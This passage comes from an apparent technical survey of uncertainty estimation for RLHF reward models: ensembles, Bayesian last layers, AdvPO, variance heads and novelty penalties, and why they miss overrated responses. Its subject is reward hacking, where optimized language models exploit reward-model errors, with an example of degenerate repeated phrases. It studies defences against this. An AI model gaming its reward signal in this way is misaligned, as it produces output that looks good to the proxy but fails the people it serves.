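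The members' constants may still differ a little on a new prompt, so a developer can subtract each member's average score over a batch of responses to that prompt. *POETS* (2026) trains several language models, derives an implied reward from each, and measures these rewards against such a group average. The batch has to be fairly large. If it held only A and B, each member's two scores would become equal and opposite, so both responses would have the same spread and receive the same penalty.

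Ensemble members trained on the same comparisons also share a scale, because under the loss a one-point lead corresponds to a 73% chance of being preferred. Reward models from different sources may not share one. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* subtracts an average from each model's scores and divides by a typical spread, both measured on data not used for training, selection or evaluation. Converting scores to ranks is not enough, because equal steps in rank need not be equal steps in quality. Rescaling across the whole dataset does not remove each model's constant for each prompt, so these constants still inflate the measured disagreement.

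### An early negative result

In 2022, Gleave and Irving tested whether disagreement within an ensemble identifies a reward model's mistakes. They used comparisons of summaries, mostly of Reddit posts, and fine-tuned every ensemble member from the same pretrained language model. Because each comparison has only two possible outcomes, they measured disagreement as the variance of the members' predicted preference probabilities. Adding a constant to a model's rewards does not change these probabilities.

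Their first test was *active learning*, in which an algorithm picks the comparisons for annotators to label next. At each step it chose the pair that looked most informative from 16 random pairs, until it had 4,096 labels. Choosing the pair with the most disagreement gave no significant gain over random choice, and neither did two other selection methods.

Gleave and Irving also checked the uncertainty estimates directly, since the selection method might have been at fault. They treated a reward model trained on the full dataset as the source of all labels, which gave them the exact probability behind every choice. Then they compared each ensemble's disagreement with its real error. The rank correlation was 0.25 with three members and only 0.36 with 42. The ensembles' average predictions were well calibrated, so they were a good guide to overall accuracy, but the ensembles were poor at identifying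 where they were wrong. Gleave and Irving suspected that the members were too similar because they were fine-tuned from the same language model.

A correlation of 0.36 is less damning than it looks. If an error is normal with variance v, and the ensemble reports v exactly, the squared error still varies randomly around v. The ordinary correlation between the two then works out to

√(Var(v) / (3 · Var(v) + 2 · mean(v)²)),

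which is always below 0.58. It is 0.45 when the variances differ from one another by as much as their average. *POETS*, which uses a limit of this kind to judge its own ensemble, reports calibrated uncertainty. Gleave and Irving used rank correlation and a different measure of error, so the limit does not carry over exactly. Still, the failure of active learning is stronger evidence against their estimates than the low correlation.

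### Coste and colleagues' experiments

Active learning and optimization require different things of an ensemble. Coste and colleagues tested optimization with the gold-model setup of Gao and colleagues. In place of human judges, a reward model with 7 billion parameters, trained on human preferences, labeled pairs of responses to 46,000 instructions. Ensembles of five smaller models were then trained on these labels. In half of the experiments, they flipped 25% of the labels, because human annotators often disagree at about that rate.

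They first ran best-of-n with up to 12,500 responses per prompt and reward models of 44 million parameters. The ensembles' final gold scores were higher than the average for a single reward model, by about 30% with clean labels and about 75% with noisy ones. With noisy labels, the gold score eventually fell as n grew under the mean rule, but not under the minimum or the mean minus 0.5 times the variance.

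A percentage gain in a reward score depends on where the scale's zero is, so the win rates are easier to interpret. A win rate here is the share of prompts on which the ensemble's response had a higher gold score than the response chosen with a single reward model. All of these results are for noisy labels.

| Method | Size of each reward model | Mean | Mean minus 0.5 × variance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
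| Best of 12,500 | 7 million | 57.7% | 61.3% |
| Best of 12,500 | 44 million | 57.8% | 58.2% |
| Best of 12,500 | 1.3 billion | 72.3% | 73.8% |
| Reinforcement learning | 7 million | 50.8% | 59.0% |
| Reinforcement learning | 1.3 billion | 56.2% | 63.1% |

In best-of-n sampling, most of the gain comes from averaging the reward models, and the uncertainty penalty adds between 0.4 and 3.6 points. In reinforcement learning, the penalty adds 7 or 8 points, although these figures vary by 3 or 4 points depending on which single model is used for comparison.

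In reinforcement learning with noisy labels, the variance between members grew about 2.5-fold during training under the mean rule, as the language model moved towards responses on which the members disagreed. Under the variance penalty, it grew by only about 20%. The variance penalty did not stop overoptimization by itself, and the gold score still declined somewhat until the researchers added a KL penalty with a weight of 0.01. This did not noticeably reduce the final gold score, whereas a single reward model needed a weight of 0.2, which did reduce it.

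An appendix result supports using several reward models. The five models had slightly different losses on held-out comparisons, but these losses did not predict which models would lead to overoptimization. Others with lower losses led to it, while the model with the highest loss did not. A developer could not have found the safe model by checking accuracy beforehand.

### What later work found

Coste and colleagues said that cautious rules practically eliminate overoptimization in best-of-n, but later results are more mixed. Eisenstein and colleagues used human comparisons and found only small differences between the rules, and the mean usually performed best or close to it. Zhang and colleagues used an ensemble of three 7-billion-parameter reward models and found that the mean minus the standard deviation performed about as well as the mean. *RewardUQ* found that the reward model's size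 and starting weights had the largest effects on accuracy and calibration. It recommends starting from a model already tuned for reward modeling, which most earlier work did not do.

Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025), in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, looked at a different outcome, the variation between training runs. They use the variance to strengthen the KL penalty, and subtract nothing from the reward. For a response y to a prompt x, ordinary training maximizes the average of r − log(π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)), where π is the language model in training and π₀ the starting model. Their version maximizes the average of

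r − s² · log(π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)).

Moving towards a response therefore costs more when the members disagree about it. Suppose that the starting model writes A and B equally often. Ordinary training would end with B 82% of the time. The variance-aware version would end with A 71% of the time. (Banerjee and colleagues state that the ideal policy weights each response by exp(r/βs²), which would give A over 99%. That formula cannot be exact, because it changes when every score rises by the same constant and their training objective does not.)

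They tested this on seven combinations of a language model and a reward source, training 80 ordinary and 80 variance-aware models for each. The average true reward was statistically indistinguishable between the two methods in every combination. With the variance-aware method, the variance of the true reward between runs was 2.5 to 9 times smaller, and fewer runs ended up worse than the starting model.

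Only one of the seven combinations used an ensemble, and its result is the most relevant to reward learning. It paired GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, with ten scoring layers on one frozen network. A larger, separate reward model provided the true values. In this combination, 29% of ordinary runs ended below the starting model, compared with 5% of variance-aware runs.

In the other six, a language model such as Gemini 1.5 Flash gave each response an interval for its aesthetic value, meant to cover the opinions of a diverse population. Training used a random number from the interval, and the midpoint counted as the true value. The reported uncertainty was therefore correct by construction, and it reflected disagreement between people, which more data would not reduce. Three of these combinations also list a learning rate of about 3 × 10⁻⁹, thousands of times smaller than in the others.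 If that figure is right, those language models would have barely changed during training.

The benefit also depended on how much the uncertainty differed between responses. Narrowing the range of allowed scores from 1–100 to 1–10 made the variances more alike, and the ratio between the two methods' spreads fell from 4.5 to 1.8. This is expected, because a correction for noise doesn't change the ranking of responses that are all equally noisy.

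### Choosing the members, the rule and the weight

**Number of members.** Coste and colleagues saw a clear improvement from three members to four and little from four to five. The gains from averaging flatten because members share errors. If any two members' errors have a correlation of ρ, averaging K members reduces the error variance as much as averaging K / (1 + (K − 1)ρ) independent members would. At ρ = 0.5, three members are equivalent to 1.5 independent ones, five are equivalent to 1.67, and no number of members is equivalent to more than 2.

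Estimating the spread takes more members than estimating the mean. Hahami and colleagues point out that the relative error of a variance estimate from K members is √(2/(K − 1)), which is 71% for five members, 47% for ten and 22% for 42. An optimizer can exploit this error too. Suppose that 1,000 responses all have the same real uncertainty and normally distributed member scores. With five members, about 18 will have a measured variance below a tenth of the real one, so they almost escape the penalty. With ten members, the average number is below one. Five members are a reasonable minimum, and ten or more are worthwhile if they share a network and need little extra compute.

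**Aggregation rule.** The mean is a sound starting point and the only one of these rules that the constants cannot distort within a prompt. A penalty is most likely to help when labels are noisy, reward models are small or reinforcement learning runs for a long time. The minimum suits a developer who has no data for tuning a penalty weight, but Eisenstein and colleagues found it worse overall than the alternatives. For small ensembles, Hahami and colleagues recommend the mean minus the variance, because five scores are too few to estimate the shape of the distribution in more detail.

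Theory gives little help in choosing the weight on the uncertainty penalty. The multiplier k in the previous section applies to the error of the score the developer uses, which is now the mean, but the standard deviation between members, s, measures the spread of single scores. If the members' errors were independent, the error of a five-member mean would be only s/√5, and a k of 3.4 would correspond to about 1.5 times s. If the errors are mostly shared, the real error is larger than s/√5 by an unknown amount. The default weight from Hahami and colleagues, 1/(2β), also fits Coste and colleagues' results badly. With the KL weight β of 0.01 that Coste and colleagues used, the default would be 50, a hundred times their actual weight of 0.5.

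The practical way to choose the weight is to try several and have people, or a stronger model outside the ensemble, judge the true value of the responses that each one selects. The ensemble's own scores cannot show which weight is best. In Coste and colleagues' experiments, most reasonable weights worked about equally well, so a coarse search should be enough.

Each reward model in the ensemble adds a scoring pass for every response, while the compute needed to generate the responses stays the same. Generating and scoring 12,500 responses to each of 1,000 prompts took Coste and colleagues about 700 GPU-hours. Memory is the tighter limit in reinforcement learning, where the reward models have to be loaded alongside the language model. Zhang and colleagues could not fit three separate reward models in memory during reinforcement learning, and their adapter ensemble gave the best results of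 the designs that did fit.

Training several scoring layers on a shared network takes even less compute and storage. Banerjee and colleagues spent 51 hours training one reward model with 2 billion parameters, and 7 more hours training ten scoring layers on top of it. The combined model takes up 9.3 GB, against roughly 90 GB for ten separate models. The ten scores for a preferred response had a variance of more than 3 in most cases. The gaps between preferred and rejected responses also varied substantially, so the scoring layers differed by more than constant offsets. These measurements don't show whether the layers disagree on the responses that the reward model overrates.

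## Estimating uncertainty from one reward model

An ensemble needs extra training or extra scoring passes, and its members may share their errors. Developers can also estimate uncertainty from a single reward model by calculating how precisely the comparisons determined its weights, training it to predict a spread along with each score, or measuring how unusual a response's hidden features are.

### A Bayesian last layer

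The last layer of a reward model computes the score r = θ · z by multiplying each number in the final internal state, the *feature vector* z, by a weight from the list θ and adding up the results. The training comparisons may determine some of these weights precisely and others hardly at all.

A Bayesian treatment starts with a prior on the weights, usually a normal distribution with mean zero and variance 1/λ for each weight. Combining this prior with the Bradley–Terry probabilities of the annotators' choices gives a posterior with no simple form. The *Laplace approximation* replaces this posterior with a normal distribution in three steps.

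1. Find the most probable weights. This is ordinary reward-model training with an added penalty of λ/2 times the squared length of θ.
2. Measure how sharply the log probability curves around that peak. With z₁ and z₂ as the features of the two responses in a comparison, p as the predicted probability that people prefer the first, and I as the identity matrix, the curvature is H = λI + sum over comparisons of p(1 − p) · (z₁ − z₂)(z₁ − z₂)ᵀ.
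3. Invert H to get the covariance matrix of the weights. The variance of a response's score is then

variance = zᵀ H⁻¹ z.

A comparison adds information only in the direction in which its two responses differ. It adds most when p is 50%.

Suppose one feature measures how well a response answers the question and another measures how much it uses lists. Both weights are 0.5, and λ = 1. In 420 comparisons the responses differ by one point in the first feature only, and in 13 they differ by one point in the second only. The predicted probability that the higher-scoring response is preferred is 62% in every comparison, so each comparison adds 0.235 to one diagonal entry of H. Including λ, the entries are about 100 and 4, so the variances of the two weights are about 0.01 and 0.25.

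| | Features | Score | Variance | Standard deviation | Score − 1 standard deviation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Response C | (3, 0) | 1.5 | 9 × 0.01 = 0.09 | 0.3 | 1.2 |
| Response D | (1, 3) | 2.0 | 0.01 + 9 × 0.25 = 2.26 | 1.5 | 0.5 |

D has the higher score, but most of it comes from a feature that the comparisons rarely tested.

Even with many comparisons, the weights can remain uncertain if the features always vary together. Suppose that in all 420 comparisons one response is a point higher in both features. The standard deviation is 0.11 for a response with features (1, 1), but 0.71 for one with features (0, 1), which has lists but no good answer, because we can't tell from the comparisons which feature people liked. Almost all of that 0.71 comes from the prior. With λ = 0.01 it would be 7.1, so where the data leave a weight undetermined, the developer's choice of prior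 sets the size of the penalty.

Best-of-n depends on the difference between two responses, and the same formula applies to the difference between their features. D leads C by 0.5 points with a standard deviation of 1.5, which gives a 63% chance that D is better. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) compares this Bayesian approach with a simpler measure, which is how far the last-layer weights would have to move to change the sign of a response's lead over the batch average. In a batch containing only C and D, that distance is 0.14. The simpler measure treats a change in either weight as equally plausible, while the Bayesian approach accounts for the first weight being much better determined.

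### Low-rank weights

The last layer holds only a small share of a reward model's weights, but a curvature matrix for all the weights would be far too large to compute. *Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (Yang, Robeyns and colleagues, 2024) instead applies the Laplace approximation to the weights of a LoRA adapter. It approximates the score as a linear function of those weights near their trained values, so the feature vector in the variance formula becomes the gradient of the score, which lists how much a small change in each adapter weight would change the score. The calculation comes after ordinary training and doesn't change the score.

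One of their examples shows the kind of text that this variance should flag. After too much reinforcement learning against a small reward model, a language model was asked about a company that gives back to the community, and it repeated phrases such as "ensure compliance and ensure quality". The reward model scored the answer 7.1, and the gold model scored it −0.9.

They tested the method on best-of-n with a 7-billion-parameter gold model, a 70-million-parameter reward model, and 12,500 responses to each of 1,000 prompts. The plain reward model's gold score began to fall at large n. Subtracting a multiple of the standard deviation or variance improved the gold scores considerably, and the variance may have worked slightly better. Ordinary ensembles also clearly beat the single model, and ensembles of Laplace models did better still.

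For those combined ensembles, Yang and colleagues assumed that the members' errors were independent and divided the sum of the members' variances by K², where K is the number of members. Five members with a variance of 1 each then have a combined variance of 0.2, whether their scores agree or range from 0 to 5. The formula does not include the disagreement between members' scores, which an ordinary ensemble uses to estimate uncertainty.

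### Adversarial policy optimization

Zhang, Ton and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*, brought the last-layer approach to reinforcement learning. Their uncertainty for a response with features z is

b · √(zᵀ M⁻¹ z), with M = λI + sum of zzᵀ over all responses in the comparisons.

They prove that the score's error stays below this amount plus a constant, with a stated probability, if the network is infinitely wide and a matrix that describes its training (the neural tangent kernel) is positive definite. Real networks have finite width, so the theorem motivates the formula but doesn't guarantee that it holds for them. For a model with 4,096 features, computing this amount takes about 17 million multiplications per response, a tiny fraction of the computation in one scoring pass.

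M adds up the features of individual responses, whereas H adds up the differences within pairs. If both responses in a pair use lists, the pair makes lists count as familiar under M, although the comparison contains no information about the value of lists. This is harmless when every candidate uses lists, but when only some do, the formula understates the uncertainty about those that do.

Zhang, Ton and colleagues tested the estimate by running reinforcement learning with no KL penalty against a 7-billion-parameter reward model. They had trained it on labels from a 13-billion-parameter gold model, with 30% of the pairs deliberately mislabeled. The uncertainty rose along with the gap between the reward model's score and the gold score, both on assistant dialogues and on summaries of Reddit posts. An ensemble of three 3-billion-parameter models, roughly the same total size, followed the gap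 less closely, especially on the summaries, and adding two more models did not help. A Gaussian process, another Bayesian method based on the same features, also followed the gap overall, but on the summaries its uncertainty rose sharply between steps 100 and 500, when the two scores still agreed.

These correlations were computed across training steps. Any quantity that grows as the language model moves away from its starting point would also correlate with the gap, so the test does not show that the estimate can identify which of several responses to one prompt is overrated.

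Penalizing every response separately assumes the worst about each one independently. But the reward model has only one set of weights, and an error that overrates responses with many lists underrates responses with few. *Adversarial policy optimization* (AdvPO) therefore uses one set of weights for all responses, the one within the confidence region that gives the lowest average score, as Zhu and colleagues' pessimistic algorithm does. It compares the current responses with reference responses, such as good answers from the dataset. If g is the average feature vector of the current responses minus that of the reference responses, the worst weights are

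θ − b · M⁻¹g / √(gᵀ M⁻¹ g),

and the language model trains on the scores that these weights give.

Suppose b = 1 and the weight variances are 0.01 and 0.25, as in the example with C and D. If two responses differ from the reference by +3 and −3 in the second feature, separate penalties deduct 1.5 from each. AdvPO penalizes the average difference, which is zero, so it deducts nothing. If both responses differ by +3, both methods deduct 1.5 on average. AdvPO therefore penalizes a general drift towards lists, but not differences that cancel out across responses.

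Zhang, Ton and colleagues tried four values of b² between 1 and 15, rather than deriving b from a confidence level, and looked for one that kept the uncertainty stable late in training and gave a high average reward on validation prompts. They then trained reward models on real human preferences and compared the resulting language models on 200 dialogue prompts and 100 summarization prompts. GPT-4 judged each pair of responses twice, with the order swapped, and three people decided the cases where its two verdicts differed or it declared a tie. The table gives the first method's wins and losses in each row. Nearly all the remaining comparisons were ties.

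| Comparison | Dialogues: wins / losses | Summaries: wins / losses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Last-layer penalty per response vs no uncertainty correction | 33.5% / 27% | 50% / 30% |
| Last-layer penalty per response vs ensemble penalty | 39.5% / 31% | 64% / 26% |
| AdvPO vs no uncertainty correction | 31% / 20% | 75% / 18% |
| AdvPO vs no correction, but with reference responses | 35.5% / 25% | 55% / 39% |
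| AdvPO vs AdvPO without reference responses | 36.5% / 30.5% | 74% / 17% |

On dialogues, the per-response penalty beat the uncorrected method by 67 wins to 54, a difference that chance alone would produce about a quarter of the time. AdvPO's large gain on summaries depends heavily on the reference responses. Its lead over the uncorrected method shrinks from 57 points to 16 when that method also uses them.

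### Predicting a mean and a variance

Another approach gives the reward model a second output. In *Uncertainty-aware Reward Model* (2024), the last layer produces the mean μ and the logarithm of the standard deviation s of a normal distribution of rewards for each response.

What s measures follows from the way such models learn. Suppose raters give numerical ratings v, and training maximizes the probability of those ratings. For each kind of response, the model then minimizes the average of

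(v − μ)² / (2s²) + log s.

Setting the derivative with respect to s to zero gives s² = average of (v − μ)², so s measures the spread of the ratings around the prediction. If half the raters give a 2 and half give a 4, the best fit is μ = 3 and s = 1, whether there are ten ratings or ten thousand. If everyone gives a 4, s shrinks towards zero.

The predicted variance is therefore mostly aleatoric. It also includes any misfit on the training data, but the loss doesn't raise s for kinds of responses absent from that data. The model extrapolates both μ and s for those responses, so it can overrate one and still predict a small variance. *Uncertainty-aware Reward Model* accordingly uses this variance for uncertainty in human preferences and disagreement among several such models for epistemic uncertainty.

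Reward variance is harder to learn from comparisons than from ratings. If each response's reward is random, the preference probability is an average over many possible leads, which pulls it towards 50%. A two-point lead normally gives an 88% preference, but if both rewards have a standard deviation of 2, the preference drops to about 73%. A one-point lead with fixed rewards gives the same figure, so no number of votes on that pair alone could distinguish the two cases. *RewardUQ* avoids the problem by attributing all randomness in people's choices to the Bradley–Terry formula, so any remaining uncertainty about the reward is epistemic.

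Some newer models represent both kinds of uncertainty. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) uses random features for the ambiguity in people's preferences and random last-layer weights for the uncertainty about the reward. According to *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026), earlier work that combined variance heads with ensembles improved both accuracy on test comparisons and the responses obtained after optimization. Those models had both parts, so the gains do not show what the variance head contributes by itself.

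### Prediction error on hidden features

*From Curiosity to Caution* (Yu, Wu and Block, 2026) adapts a technique that reinforcement learning researchers use to encourage exploration. One network learns to predict the output of a second, fixed network. Its predictions are accurate in familiar situations and poor in new ones, so an exploring agent gets a bonus where the error is large. Yu and colleagues turned this bonus into a penalty.

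1. Take the hidden state after an early layer of the frozen reward model (the tenth, in most of their experiments) as the target.
2. Let the language model answer a set of training prompts. Nobody has to label the answers.
3. Train a small network to predict the target for these answers, minimizing the squared error.
4. For each new candidate, compute the squared prediction error. Rescale the scores and the errors to have mean 0 and variance 1, and select the candidate with the best weighted combination of a high score and a low error.

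This penalty measures how far a response is from the language model's typical answers, a proxy for the text on which the reward model is reliable. It uses no information about the human comparisons.

The main test used Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small language model, and a reward model trained on OpenAssistant data. Yu and colleagues trained the predictor only on grade-school mathematics problems (GSM8K), then applied it to harder mathematics (MATH-500) and to a varied set of reasoning tasks (BIG-Bench Hard) as well. Each cell gives the highest accuracy across all n up to 512, followed by the accuracy at n = 512.

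| Selection by | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BIG-Bench Hard |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reward model | 79.3%, 71.5% | 11.5%, 8.5% | 17.3%, 1.7% |
| Penalty alone | 81.3%, 80.3% | 13.6%, 11.9% | 22.9%, 22.1% |
| Reward model with penalty | 82.6%, 81.1% | 12.3%, 10.1% | 18.5%, 11.0% |

On GSM8K, the penalty kept accuracy at 81.1% at n = 512, where the plain reward model had fallen to 71.5%. On a scale from 0 (reward model alone) to 1 (penalty alone), weights from 0.6 to 1 all gave about 80% or 81% at n = 512, so the penalty did not depend on fine tuning. The features mattered more than the weight. When the predictor had to match a randomly initialized network instead of the reward model, no weight gave more than 74.9%.

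### When the penalty works better alone

On the two harder sets, the penalty alone beat the combination of reward and penalty. On BIG-Bench Hard, accuracy fell from 17.3% to 1.7% as n grew. An uninformative score would have left accuracy the same for every n, so among the highest scores there, a higher score was evidence of a wrong answer. Yu and colleagues explain that the problems are much harder than those the reward model was trained on, so it rewards responses that superficially resemble good ones. A larger penalty reduces the score's influence but doesn't correct the score.

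Choosing the response with the lowest penalty reached 22.1% at n = 512, which is better than random choice. Every rule returns a random response at n = 1, so the reward model's peak of 17.3% is roughly an upper limit on random choice. If the penalty measured only how unreliable each score is, it would contain no information about quality and would do no better than random. Typical-looking answers must therefore have been correct more often than unusual ones.

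Part of the reason is formatting. The prompt told the language model to put its final number after a fixed marker. In one example, the reward model ranked a wordy, wrong response without the marker first of 1,000, and the penalty moved it to 996th. In another, the penalty moved a short, correct and properly formatted answer from 976th to first. Yu and colleagues note that on the easier problems most responses contain the right answer but some ignore the required format, and the penalty filters those out. A simple program could also check the format, so the 9.6-point gain on GSM8K overstates what the penalty adds to a system that already has such a check.

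### The linear theorem

Yu and colleagues also prove that their penalty beats best-of-n in a simplified setting. They assume that

- each response to a prompt is a vector drawn from a normal distribution centred on zero;
- the true value is a linear function of that vector and depends only on a few directions, which together form a subspace V;
- the reward model is also linear, is exactly right within V and may be arbitrarily wrong outside it;
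- the predictor trains to convergence on responses that lie entirely within V, and its output has many more dimensions than V;
- the penalty weight is proportional to the size of the reward model's error outside V.

Training changes the predictor's weights only along directions that appear in its data, so outside V the predictor keeps its random starting weights. Its error there is proportional to how far a response lies outside V. The penalty then cancels the reward model's error, and the expected regret stays below a limit that does not depend on n. The true value of the best response grows with n, so the regret becomes a negligible share of it. Without the penalty, best-of-n loses a constant share of that value, which is 29% if the variance from outside V equals the variance of the true values.

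The theorem depends heavily on the assumption that the true value ignores everything outside V, which means that no response can be good in a way the data did not cover. It also requires that the predictor data lie within V and the candidates do not, but in the experiments the same language model wrote both. In the theorem's setting, the true value of the selected response never falls as n grows, as in the earlier best-of-n example with normal errors, so the theorem does not explain the decline that the penalty reduced in practice.

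### Calibration and optimized results

*RewardUQ* compared four ways of estimating epistemic uncertainty: an ensemble of 20 small scoring heads on a frozen network, an ensemble of eight LoRA adapters, a Bayesian last layer, and *dropout*, which randomly switches off part of a network and scores the response again. The models ranged from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters and were trained on three sets of comparisons: UltraFeedback (about 62,000 pairs), Skywork (77,000) and Tulu 3 (273,000). They were tested on RewardBench, a separate set of comparisons.

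To measure calibration, *RewardUQ* groups predictions by their stated probability and compares each group's average with how often people preferred the response. It also checks the upper and lower bounds on each probability. With an uncertainty multiplier of 0.5, the reward intervals are 1.35 to 1.65 for C and 1.25 to 2.75 for D, so the probability that people prefer D lies between 40% and 80%. The bound error counts only actual frequencies that fall outside the bounds, so bounds of 0% and 100% would never produce an error. *RewardUQ* therefore also ranks methods by a score that rises when correct predictions have non-overlapping intervals and falls when wrong ones do.

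No method was clearly the best calibrated. For models with 0.6 and 4 billion parameters trained on UltraFeedback, all four methods had prediction errors below 0.1 and bound errors below 0.01. On the combined ranking, the Bayesian last layer came first in most settings but ranked below the ensemble of heads on UltraFeedback. Both of these methods use frozen features, so the advice to start from a network tuned for reward modeling matters most for them. On a general-purpose network, they did worse than the adapters and dropout, whose training adjusts the whole network.

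To save computation, the Bayesian layer in this comparison left out the factor p(1 − p) in H, which is never more than 0.25. In the earlier example, this omission would lower D's standard deviation from 1.5 to 0.8. The bounds used a multiplier of 0.5 for the Bayesian layer and 2 for the ensemble of heads and for dropout, so the similar calibration of the final intervals does not mean that the raw uncertainties were equally accurate.

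*RewardUQ* does not show whether better calibration leads to better optimized results, because it leaves out optimization to avoid mixing its effects with the quality of the estimates. The nearest evidence comes from AdvPO's comparison on summaries, where the last-layer estimate tracked the gap to the gold score better than the small ensemble did and also led to better summaries, by 64% to 26%. But the ensemble's reward was itself the average of smaller models' scores, so its worse summaries could come from a worse reward rather than worse uncertainty estimates. In tests by Yu and colleagues, predictors that matched the reward model's features about twice as closely gave slightly lower accuracy at n = 512 (78% to 80%, against 81% to 82% for the cruder ones), probably because a very good predictor is also accurate on the unusual responses that it should flag.

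## Why the penalty fails on the outputs the optimizer selects

The optimizer's curse also applies to penalized scores. Suppose a response has true value μ, score μ + e and reported uncertainty u. Its penalized score is μ + e − k · u, so selection favours responses with a large e − k · u. This term is large when the reward model greatly overrates a response and the reported uncertainty is small. The guarantee for lower confidence bounds excludes this case because it rests on the assumption that no error exceeds k · u.

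The penalty also adds noise. Suppose five reward models score each response with independent normal errors of standard deviation 1, and all responses are equally uncertain. The error in the mean score then has a standard deviation of 0.45. The measured standard deviation of the five scores, s, also varies by chance from response to response, with a standard deviation of about 0.34. Subtracting 2s therefore adds noise of 0.68, which is more than the noise already in the mean score. If true values also have a standard deviation of 1, the best of 16 responses has an average true value of 1.61 when we select by the mean and about 1.4 when we select by the mean minus 2s. Subtracting 0.5s would barely reduce the average true value, since it adds noise of only 0.17.

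### One response in a thousand

Reported uncertainty can be accurate for nearly every response but wrong for the selected one. Suppose true values have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. For 999 responses in 1,000, the reward model's errors have a standard deviation of 0.5. It overrates the remaining one by 8 points, perhaps because of a phrase that raises the score without improving the response. The reported uncertainty is 0.5 for all of them, so any penalty based on it lowers every score equally without changing the ranking.

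The chance that n candidates include at least one overrated response is 1 − 0.999ⁿ. When one is present, it almost always wins.

| Candidates n | Chance of at least one overrated response | Average true value of the selected response | The same, if no response were overrated |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 16 | 1.6% | 1.55 | 1.58 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 1.24 | 2.90 |
| 4,096 | 98% | 0.99 | 3.24 |

An ordinary calibration test would miss this. If the reported uncertainty were exactly right, 4.55% of errors would be more than twice as large as it, and here 4.65% are. A developer who checks 500 random responses has a 61% chance of finding no overrated ones. But among the responses that best-of-1,000 selects, 63% have an error 16 times the reported uncertainty.

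Better detection of overrated responses allows a larger search. If the uncertainty estimate flagged nine in ten of them, the chance that the search includes at least one it missed would fall from 63% to 9.5% at n = 1,000, but would return to 63% at n = 10,000.

Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, propose choosing n at the point where average true value peaks, which requires examples with known true values. They state that, for any bounded true value, the average either moves in one direction as n grows or turns exactly once. This claim is too strong. In this example, the average true value peaks at about 2.0 near n = 150, falls to about 0.9 near n = 2,500, and is back up to about 1.7 at n = 16,000, because such a large search finds many overrated responses and picks the best of them. Capping true values at plus or minus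 5 to make them bounded would hardly change these figures. A developer looking for the peak should therefore test a wide range of n.

Methods that penalize uncertainty need the reported uncertainty to be related to the error. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) assumes that some function of the uncertainty limits how wrong the reward can be. The method lowers its confidence in an action according to how much several value networks disagree and how much human ratings vary. In the example above, only a function that allows for an error of 8 on every response would satisfy the assumption, and a penalty of that size on every response would not help choose between them.

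Developers can't easily close the gap by training on known failures. Yu and colleagues point out that representative good responses are fairly easy to collect, but describing every way to exploit a reward model is intractable. Their method needs no such list because it penalizes unusual responses, but this helps only if the overrated responses are unusual in the features it measures.

### Errors that reward models share

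With an ensemble, the most likely cause of a large error with a small reported uncertainty is a mistake that all the members make. Suppose J reward models score a response with true value q. Model j gives the score q + e(j), where the errors average zero and have variance σ², and the errors of any two models have correlation ρ. The variance of the mean error ē adds up J variances and J(J − 1) covariances:

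variance of ē = [Jσ² + J(J − 1)ρσ²] / J² = σ² · [1/J + ρ(J − 1)/J].

Disagreement is the average squared distance between the members' scores and their mean. The true value cancels out of each distance, which leaves e(j) − ē. The average of the squares equals the average of e(j)² minus ē², so

expected disagreement = σ² − variance of ē = σ² · (1 − ρ)(J − 1)/J.

With five models and ρ = 0.5, the mean has 0.6 times the error variance of a single model, and the expected disagreement is 0.4 times that variance. Adding models never brings the error variance of the mean below 0.5σ². (Dividing by J − 1 instead of J when measuring disagreement would give 0.5σ² for any number of models.)

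The next table shows five models with different correlations, in units of σ².

| Correlation ρ | Error variance of the mean | Expected disagreement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| 0.9 | 0.92 | 0.08 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0 |

The two columns always add up to 1, so for a given σ, disagreement falls as the real error of the mean rises. Suppose the models' errors are independent on one response and have a correlation of 0.9 on another. A penalty of one standard deviation of disagreement takes about 0.89σ off the first response's score and 0.28σ off the second's, even though the mean score's typical error is about twice as large for the second.

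Adding models improves the selection slightly. With σ = 1 and true values of variance 1, the response selected from 1,000 using one model has an average true value of 2.29. With ρ = 0.5, this rises to 2.56 for five models and 2.65 for an unlimited number. Five models with independent errors would reach 2.96.

Correlations around 0.5 seem realistic. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab) found that four reward models from three families were equivalent to about 1.5 independent ones, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.56. The paper measured errors against another reward model, whose own errors inflate the correlation. It cites Kohli (2026), who found that nine frontier language models from seven families, used as judges, were worth about two independent votes. It also cites Josef Chen (2026), who shows that correlations between pairs of models don't determine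 how often all the models fail on the same question. This matters because a large search selects for the cases where they all fail.

### Why the scores can't reveal a shared error

Afrin and Shihab prove that no analysis of the ensemble's scores can detect a shared error without outside evidence or further assumptions. Take any function h that gives each response a number and averages zero over the responses the language model might write. Now suppose that the true value of every response is q + h instead of q, and that every model's error is e(j) − h instead of e(j). Each score is the sum of the true value and the error, so h cancels:

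(q + h) + (e(j) − h) = q + e(j).

The scores stay the same, and so does anything a developer could calculate from them, such as their mean and disagreement. But the error of the mean changes by h. Since h can be any such function, the scores are consistent with many different true values.

For example, suppose that half of the responses to a prompt use lists, and all five reward models give 0.75 to responses with lists and −0.75 to the others. People might prefer lists by 1.5 points, in which case the models are exactly right, or they might not care, in which case all five models overrate lists. The models' disagreement is zero in both cases, so a lower confidence bound computed from it would equal the score, and best-of-n would return a response with a list whenever at least one of the samples has one.

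The proof doesn't depend on the number of models or the shape of their errors. The human comparisons used in training are outside evidence, but only about text similar to what the annotators compared. For other text, a developer needs judgements from outside the ensemble or a model of how the errors arise. CARE takes the second approach. It assumes that the scores reflect quality plus hidden factors that several judges share, and tries to separate the two.

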